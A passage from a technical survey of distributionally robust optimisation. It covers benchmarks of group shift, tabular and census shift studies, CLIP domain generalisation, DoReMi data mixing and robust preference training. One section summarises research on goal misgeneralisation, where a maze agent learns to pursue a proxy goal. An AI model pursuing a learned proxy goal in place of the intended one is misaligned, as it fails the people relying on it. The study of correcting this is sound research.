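- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer in training than in deployment.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes never occur in training, such as a new type of background.

Half of the datasets combine several of these. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the developer has no group labels for training or for choosing a model. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and NICO++ contains photographs of objects in different settings, some of which are missing from the training set. DFR retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data.

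| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CVaR-DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 50.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 63.8 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 66.2 |

Group DRO beats ERM by 4.6 points on average, but by only 2.0 points when CheXpert is excluded. CVaR-DRO, which doesn't need groups, scores below ERM on average, mainly because it does much worse than ERM on MultiNLI and on a set of clinical notes.

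Yang and colleagues found consistent gains across all the algorithms under spurious correlation and class imbalance. The algorithms brought little improvement under attribute imbalance and did worse than ERM under attribute generalisation.

To find out why, they balanced the data for either the feature extractor or the final classifier and left the other as it was. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and by 11.9 under class imbalance, but had no effect under attribute imbalance. Balancing the feature extractor's data did raise accuracy under attribute imbalance, but by only 1.1 points. Under attribute generalisation, both changes lowered it by 0.4 points. Methods that keep ERM's features and correct the classifier therefore work only where those features are good enough.

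### Group labels and the cost in precision

Without group labels, group DRO treats each class as a group, so the table shows how well it protects classes. Group labels for the training data improve group DRO considerably but make no difference to methods that don't use them, such as ERM and Just Train Twice.

When the validation data have no group labels, choosing models by accuracy on the worst class avoids most of the loss in worst-group accuracy. On CheXpert, choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 30.9 points below the best available, while choosing by worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 0.4 points.

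An invented example shows how the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision can arise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show disease. Model A detects 60 of them and raises 40 false alarms. It correctly classifies 60% of the diseased X-rays and 96% of the healthy ones, and 60% of its alarms are correct. Model B detects 80 and raises 180 false alarms. Its accuracy is 80% in both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is higher than A's, but only 31% of its alarms are correct. Whether B is better depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

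### Tabular data and boosted trees

Banks, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in tables. The strongest ordinary methods for such data are often boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with 100 tuning trials per method on each task.

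The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned boosted trees lost accuracy under the shift. They lost 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly, 22.6 points when predicting repayment of home-equity loans after borrowers' estimated risk level changed, and only 1.3 points when predicting income in a new region.

No method, including chi-square DRO, CVaR-DRO and group DRO, consistently beat the boosted trees. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between standard and OOD accuracy, but they did so by lowering standard accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy.

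Gardner and colleagues used the DRO methods in this study to train ordinary neural networks, so a comparison with boosted trees mixes the effect of the objective with that of the model. They also made a first attempt to combine robust objectives with stronger tabular networks. This didn't change the overall findings, though they call for a fuller test.

In TableShift, standard and OOD accuracy were also strongly correlated (0.81) across tasks and models. Part of this correlation may reflect differences between tasks, since an easy task tends to produce high accuracy on both test sets with any method. This makes the correlation weaker evidence that improving a model's standard accuracy on one task will also improve its OOD accuracy on that task.

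### Separating the two kinds of shift

WhyShift, a study of census and traffic data by Liu and colleagues, examines each shift separately. The 2023 version compares 22 methods on five datasets, with 86,000 model configurations. An August 2025 revision covers 45 methods, eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 90,000 configurations. Its main findings are that Y|X shifts are the most common and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

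To tell the two kinds of shift apart, they used a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). The difficulty is that one can compare how labels depend on inputs only for inputs that occur in both places. The method therefore defines a shared distribution $S$ that favours such inputs:

$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

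Here $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in the source $P$ and the target $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be a fixed model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the source relation, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target relation. The total rise in loss then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{source to shared inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{Y|X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{shared to target inputs}}$$

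The middle part compares how labels depend on inputs in the source and the target, using the same inputs for both, and the first and last parts measure the effect of changing the inputs. For example, suppose 80% of people in the source are young and 20% are old, and the target reverses these shares. The model's error rate is 10% for the young and 20% for the old in the source, and 15% and 30% in the target, so total error rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution is half young and half old, which makes the three parts 3.0, 7.5 and 4.5 percentage points. The middle part is the Y|X shift, so that shift causes half of the rise.

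In practice, a classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Examples that it can't confidently assign to either get more weight, so that both weighted samples approximate $S$. The method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels for inputs that occur only in the target, so it attributes any loss there to the change in inputs.

The table lists the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues studied most closely. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy across methods and settings that source accuracy explains.

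| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | Explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
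| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

Source accuracy is a good guide only in the last two rows, where changes in the inputs dominate. The researchers created the shift in the last row by resampling, because they found few natural shifts of this kind.

DRO was competitive on moving house, taxi journeys and the shift to older Californians, but did worse on the other four. Two of these three are strong Y|X shifts and the other is the purest covariate shift, so the type of shift alone doesn't predict when DRO will work. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings. Their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did, so they seem to do well in the target mainly because they are more accurate in the source.

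As in TableShift, the DRO methods trained neural networks, which puts them at a disadvantage against trees. It is fairer to compare them with ordinary training (ERM) of the same network. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) report no significant improvement over ERM in their conference tutorial, *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts*.

### Why the ambiguity set made little difference

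Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes a further analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The analysis relates target accuracy to the model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the type and radius of the ambiguity set, the kind of shift, and the rule for choosing hyperparameters. The model class had the largest effect. An ambiguity set that helped with one prediction task could hurt with another. DRO was unreliable even when measured by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to its objective.

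One reason is that the distributions DRO prepares for don't resemble those the model meets in use. The researchers trained boosted trees on the worst-case distribution that KL-based DRO had found for the health-insurance task. This improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states, so most states would have lost accuracy without any benefit.

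Tuning is another reason. Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method for every source-target pair and normally chose among them using source data. It made no significant difference whether they chose by average accuracy, worst-subgroup accuracy or the gap between subgroups. When they used labelled target data instead, DRO improved markedly on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Some DRO settings therefore suited this shift but could not be identified from the source data. Choosing with target data also improved tree ensembles, but it helped methods that rebalance classes or groups only a little.

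### Modelling the shift from data

Namkoong argues that researchers usually choose ambiguity sets for mathematical convenience and should instead derive them from shifts they have observed, which he calls an inductive approach. One version lets the adversary change only some of the variables. For a shift between age groups, the modeller finds the variables whose distributions differ most between groups and allows only those to vary. In the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most, so the modeller would let the adversary change that relation. Accuracy varied a lot with the choice of variables, so a wrong choice can lower it considerably.

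The strongest results came from changing the data. Liu and colleagues trained one income model on Californian data and another on Puerto Rican data, then fitted a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly university-educated people in fields such as management, business, law and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group to the Californian training data raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican examples.

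The occupations also suggested a cause. Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans speak mainly Spanish, but the dataset didn't record how well people spoke English. When the researchers added this variable from the census, all the algorithms improved. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop from California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

Reweighting the original table could not have supplied this information, because the table didn't contain it. The remedy was also specific to one shift, since the same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota. Finding it required labelled data from Puerto Rico, which a developer may not have before deployment. Liu and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous test of a general procedure.

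### Large pretrained models

DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Larger models have since replaced them and give different results. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from about 400 million pairs. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of CLIP and other pretrained models, using the four styles of PACS. With ERM alone, the largest CLIP model averaged 98.6% on unseen styles, compared with 85.5% for an ImageNet-pretrained network trained with ERM in the earlier DomainBed tables.

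The paper's own method, which gives the classifier a text description of each style, usually helped mid-sized models. But it raised one mid-sized CLIP model's average only from 96.7% to 96.8%, and gains for the largest models were marginal. Scores on PACS are now so high that the benchmark can barely show whether a robust method helps.

Harder collections of datasets leave more room for improvement. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) averages results over PACS, DomainNet and three other datasets. CLIP without further training scored 70.3%, ERM 74.3% and invariant risk minimisation 75.8%. The paper's own method, which trains models on separate domains and merges them, reached 79.0%. Other methods can therefore beat ERM when using a large pretrained model, but these gains don't come from worst-case training, so they provide little evidence about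 DRO.

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently and significantly when they moved from the standard ImageNet collection to larger and more varied pretraining data. The conference tutorial likewise attributes CLIP's robustness to its data rather than its loss function or architecture. It adds that more data doesn't always help, and that relevant data can be expensive in fields such as medicine.

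It is unclear how much of this counts as OOD generalisation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised DomainBed for leaving the role of pretrained weights undefined, since pretraining can leak information about a supposedly unseen domain. The concern is greater for models trained on images from across the internet, which almost certainly include sketches and cartoons. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence of such contamination and questions whether the usual tests are hard enough for CLIP. A high score is still useful to someone whose images resemble the pretraining data, but it does not reliably predict performance on images from a new kind of medical scanner.

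### Whether the benchmarks test the right shift

Defenders of DRO can object that an average over unrelated shifts doesn't test a method built for one of them. Kuhn and colleagues define an ambiguity set as the distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information. On that view, the modeller's main contribution is this information, and a generic ball around the training data leaves it out. Namkoong, who helped develop DRO and also worked on the critical studies, considers DRO useful when the modeller can describe the real shift succinctly, as with differences between demographic groups.

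Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that ERM often wins because popular benchmarks don't include the changes in spurious correlations that would harm it. If cows in the test images still mostly stand on grass, a model that relies on grass loses little accuracy, and a method that ignores grass gives up a useful clue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make models with higher in-distribution accuracy less accurate on OOD data, a failure that benchmarks without these conditions would miss.

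SubpopBench partly supports the objection, because its algorithms helped under only two kinds of shift. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined its datasets further and found that they often give conflicting rankings of methods. In one set of published results, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, but it led on both datasets when no group labels were available. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the WILDS datasets.

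They measured how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty by comparing two models on the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training. A high $K$ means that the reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a main source of difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. MultiNLI also failed a test of whether datasets with similar $K$ rank methods similarly. Group DRO's clear lead on MultiNLI when group labels are available is therefore doubtful evidence that it corrects spurious correlations.

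If the defenders are right, choosing a method by its results on a similar shift should work better than choosing by its overall average. Bell and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with group labels available. For each dataset, they compared group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, with the method that had done best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. The matched method did better on six of the eight datasets, but its mean advantage in worst-group accuracy was only about 0.3 points. On MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, the matched method scored 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for group DRO and 80.0% for simply resampling the data.

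## Robust optimisation in language model training

A language model learns from a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books, code and medical papers, and its developer must decide how much of each to include. The developer seldom knows exactly what people will use the model for, so the mixture may suit some uses badly. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied group DRO to this problem in *DoReMi*, treating each source as a group. They used group DRO on a small model to find good proportions, then trained a much larger model on that mixture in the ordinary way.

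### Excess loss and regret

A language model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if each next token were equally likely to be any of 32.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed how extra data can harm a model. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding 4.5 million news sentences, so that reviews made up only 10% of the data, raised this to 43.

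CVaR, which trains on the fraction of the data with the highest loss, gave worse results. With the fraction set to 20%, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80, because the worst fifth can consist entirely of garbled sentences that resemble no real test data. Oren and colleagues therefore clustered the sentences into ten topics and let the adversary reweight whole topics, not individual sentences.

Another problem was that some text is inherently harder to predict. Suppose domain A has a loss of 3.0, of which 2.9 is unavoidable, and domain B has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.5 is unavoidable. DRO on the raw loss puts the weight on A, where further training can reduce the loss by at most 0.1. The excess loss, which is the loss minus the unavoidable part, is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so DRO on the excess loss puts the weight on B.

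Oren and colleagues minimise the worst-case excess loss over topics:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\ \sum_z q_z\,\big[L_z(\theta)-H_z\big]$$

Here $L_z$ is the model's loss on topic $z$, and $q_z$ is the adversary's weight on the topic, at most $1/\alpha$ times the topic's share of the data. $H_z$ is the topic's entropy, the lowest average loss that any model could reach. They estimated it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. Such a crude model overestimates the entropy, but the error is harmless if it is the same for every topic, because it doesn't change their ranking.

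When reviews made up 10% of the training data, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which was not in the training data. Without the entropy term, the method concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. When the training data contained only reviews, the cautious setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ raised perplexity by about 2 points.

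Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the same idea for prediction in general. They define a model's regret on a distribution $P$ as its expected loss $R_P$ minus that of the best available model, and they minimise the largest regret in the ambiguity set:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Big[R_P(f)-\inf_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(f')\Big]$$

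In their example, a learner must choose one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to estimate the means of two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table gives the expected squared losses.

| Estimate | Loss when the value is always 0.1 | Loss when it is 0 or 1 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
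| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because its worst loss is slightly lower. Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable loss of 0.25 on the noisy distribution and selects 0.3, which is the better compromise between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

Minimax regret can also lead to a poor choice of model. Agarwal and Zhang describe a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another with a loss of slightly over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The second model looks clearly preferable, and DRO selects it. But a third model has zero loss on the first distribution, which makes regret there the deciding factor. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model because its loss on that distribution is slightly lower, despite its loss of 0.9 on the second.

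### How DoReMi chooses a mixture

Measuring regret exactly would require the best possible model for every source. Xie and colleagues use a single small model as a stand-in:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the default proportions of the dataset.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, giving more weight to the sources on which its loss most exceeds that of the reference model.
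3. Average the source weights over all the training steps, and discard the proxy model.
4. Train the large model on text drawn in these average proportions.

With $L_i$ for the loss per token on source $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for the weight of that source, the proxy model's objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The algorithm updates the weights as in group DRO, but uses the excess loss instead of the ordinary loss. The proxy model may have a lower loss than the reference model on some tokens, so the algorithm sets any negative excess loss to zero.

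A source gets little weight if both models predict it well or both predict it poorly. It gets a lot of weight if the reference model has learned to predict it but the proxy model has not yet. Xie and colleagues got smaller gains when they used only one model to set the weights, favouring either the sources hardest for the proxy model or those easiest for the reference model.

The reference model is an imperfect guide to what is learnable. If the starting mixture contains very little of a source, the reference model may predict it badly, making the source look harder than it is. Xie and colleagues found that the choice of reference model can affect the weights. One remedy is to repeat the procedure, training the next reference model on the new mixture.

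### What the new mixture achieved

The main experiment used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Its makers had chosen the default proportion of each source by judgement. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The 8-billion-parameter model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the default mixture, averaged over five tasks, mostly question answering. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times faster. The mixture changed drastically, as these examples show.

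| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text, and also few for very unpredictable text, because there it can do little better than spread its guesses widely. Training on more text of medium difficulty can then improve predictions on the other sources.

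A proxy model with 1 billion parameters did worse than an ordinarily trained model of that size on all 22 sources, yet its weights improved an ordinary model of the same size on 19 of them. Group DRO was therefore more useful here for choosing data than for training a model, which fits its poor results on the benchmarks in the previous section. Pretraining also avoids the difficulty that Zhai and colleagues identified with reweighting. A language model's loss stays well above zero on its huge training corpus, so the proportions of the sources continue to influence what it learns.

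The weights varied with the size of the proxy model. When the proxy had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the largest increase went to a different collection of web text. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture had an average loss of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the smaller proxy's mixture and 1.64 for the default. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well on larger models.

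They also tried the method on the data used to train Google's GLaM model, which comes from eight sources, starting from equal proportions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the first round's mixture was about as accurate as one trained on equal proportions. The second round's mixture performed as well as one that GLaM's developers had tuned using tasks from the test itself. That is a good result for a method that did not use those tasks, but changing the mixture had less effect here than on the Pile.

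### Learned mixtures against equal proportions

The 6.5-point gain is over the Pile's default mixture, which a simple alternative might also have beaten. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several existing methods of choosing proportions with the simplest one, which takes the same amount of text from every source. In tests of 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources, none of the existing methods beat equal proportions on all six.

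The table shows the change in average perplexity relative to equal proportions, so negative numbers are improvements. Skill-It first measures how training on each source affects the loss on every other source, which takes one extra training run per source. Chen and colleagues propose the Aioli method.

| Sources | Perplexity with equal proportions | DoReMi | Skill-It | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
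| Preprints, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 web pages | 36.0 | +5.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Preprints, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl web pages, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

DoReMi did better than equal proportions in three of the six settings, and both of its large failures were on mixtures of code and web text. It is designed to minimise worst-case excess loss, so a test of average perplexity doesn't measure exactly what it optimises. But Xie and colleagues reported lower average perplexity as one of its benefits.

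Chen and colleagues trace the failures to an assumption about how sources affect one another. They write the loss on source $i$ after the next round of training as

$$L_i^{t+1}=L_i^t-\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of source $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the effect of training on source $j$ on the loss for source $i$. When they fitted this equation to real training runs, it described the losses very well. DoReMi's update rule corresponds to setting $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, as if reading books never helped a model to predict Wikipedia. Methods whose assumed effects were closer to the measured ones tended to do better, although the relation was only moderately strong.

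Aioli estimates these effects during training. In each round it trains briefly on mixtures that favour one source at a time, records how the loss changes on every source, and adjusts the proportions accordingly. It beat equal proportions in all six settings without extra training runs, but it lowered perplexity by an average of only 0.27 points, or roughly 1%.

Aioli helped more when methods had learned their proportions on shortened runs, as a developer with a limited budget might do. Using Aioli to adjust those proportions during the full run improved perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average.

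DoReMi therefore succeeded most clearly at 8 billion parameters against a mixture chosen by judgement, and failed most clearly at 160 million parameters against equal proportions. In the GLaM experiment, which used 8 billion parameters and the stricter comparison with equal proportions, a single round brought no clear gain. Even 8 billion parameters is small compared with the strongest models of 2026.

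### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers usually adjust a language model to human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and further training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. The annotators may not resemble the people who later use the model, so their preferences may differ. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such shifts to differences among annotators, biased selection and changes over time.

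In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

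Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss, so the largest group of annotators has the most influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead:

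$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D_g}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}\big]$$

$D_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$, and each prompt includes a description of the group. The training algorithm is close to that of group DRO, but corrects for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage.

In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting each example in inverse proportion to its group's size worked almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, this weighting had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worst group's loss. In a few variants, a robust version with a squared loss overfitted and chose worse actions than the non-robust version.

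Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, the robust method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country with the worst results, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It gave the most weight to two countries on which the model had performed worse before preference training.

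This is easier than serving a mixed public. Every prompt named the country, so the model could learn separate answers for different countries without having to reconcile them. Training towards the most popular answer also leaves out minorities within a country.

The objective has the weakness that excess loss was meant to correct. If the annotators in one group split evenly on every comparison, no model can bring the loss for that group below $\log 2\approx0.69$. If those in another group agree 90% of the time, the lowest possible loss is about 0.33. Training for the worst raw loss would then favour the divided group even when the model can't improve there. Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing the average loss with the worst-group loss, but the developer has to choose the balance.

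Worst-case optimisation can also be applied through the reward. Ramesh and colleagues prove that making the reward-learning step robust across groups leads to the same DPO objective as making the later policy step robust. They contrast their approach with MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation, then trains the language model for whichever subpopulation it serves worst.

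### Preference training without groups

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, drop the group labels and protect against every preference distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. They offer two versions. KLDPO applies the KL reweighting described earlier to the DPO loss, with the temperature fixed in advance. WDPO uses a Wasserstein set, which they approximate with a penalty:

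$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{DPO}}]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\ell_{\text{DPO}}\|^2}$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the example $z$ changes slightly, so the penalty favours models that are less sensitive to small changes in the data.

For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ for both versions, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would prove the same rate for both versions as for ordinary DPO.

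In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, an early and very small language model, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it as the reward shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training preferences but got worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. The robust versions did better on all five.

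Their largest experiment used Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and standard tests of ability. The table gives KLDPO's percentage scores at a temperature of 0.005.

| Test | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55 | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 19 | 3 | 24 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 45 | 46 | 50 | 51 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 24 | 26 | 29 | 29 |
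| Reasoning about stories (MUSR) | 36 | 35 | 44 | 34 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 30 | 32 | 33 | 37 |

The gains in mathematics and instruction-following are large, but they are weak evidence of robustness to different people's preferences, which these tests don't measure. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% in mathematics after ordinary DPO, which suggests that DPO may have damaged it. KLDPO may therefore have helped mainly by doing less damage, but Xu and colleagues don't list the models' scores before preference training, which are needed to check this. The preferences also came from an automatic reward model rather than human annotators.

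Other methods protect against different shifts. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers changes in the prompts, which are covariate shifts, and lets the adversary move up to a fixed share of the probability from some prompts to others. *TPO* (2026) combines changes in group proportions, in the prompts within each group and in the preferences for a given prompt. Changes in the preferences are Y|X shifts, and no single response can satisfy two users who want opposite things from the same prompt.

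*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the preference labels used in robust DPO can be systematically wrong, and that the distance between examples in a Wasserstein set may not match what people consider similar. It also warns that optimising conservatively can make the model less useful on average. Wrong labels are a particular concern for KLDPO because they harmed DRO so much on the COMPAS data.

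### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Minimax regret may also help when an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes and the return, or total reward, lies between 0 and 1. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so ordinary training may leave the error uncorrected. An adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret would keep choosing ones with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learned to follow it. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$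 of the best possible return under any mixture of the available mazes, provided it can see the whole maze. Maximising the worst-case return does not guarantee this, because the adversary can settle on mazes where even the best agent earns little. In simple grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, though they sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach requires a simulator that can generate mazes that expose the error and a reward that remains correct in them, which may be hard to provide outside a grid world.

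## Synthetic medical images for diagnosis at new hospitals

A diagnostic model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the scanners, staining procedures and patients differ from those in its training data. Expert labels are expensive, and for a rare disease there may be few images to label. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used diffusion models to make extra training images for three tasks: finding cancer in lymph-node tissue, detecting disease in chest X-rays and identifying skin conditions. Results on data from new places improved in all three tasks. However, the gain over a strong baseline was small for tissue, and the generator for skin images had learned from unlabelled images of the test populations.

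### Building the training set

The method has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the labelled images and any available unlabelled ones. The model receives each image with its diagnosis and sometimes an attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. For unlabelled images, zeros take the place of the diagnosis.
2. If the task needs larger images, train a second diffusion model to enlarge them. This takes X-rays from 64 to 224 pixels across and skin images from 64 to 256. Tissue patches are only 96 pixels across, so one model is enough.
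3. Generate images for chosen combinations of diagnosis and attribute. Each diagnosis stays as common as in the real data, but every value of the attribute gets an equal share.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

With $\alpha$ for the share of real images and $\hat p$ for the generator's distribution, the classifier minimises

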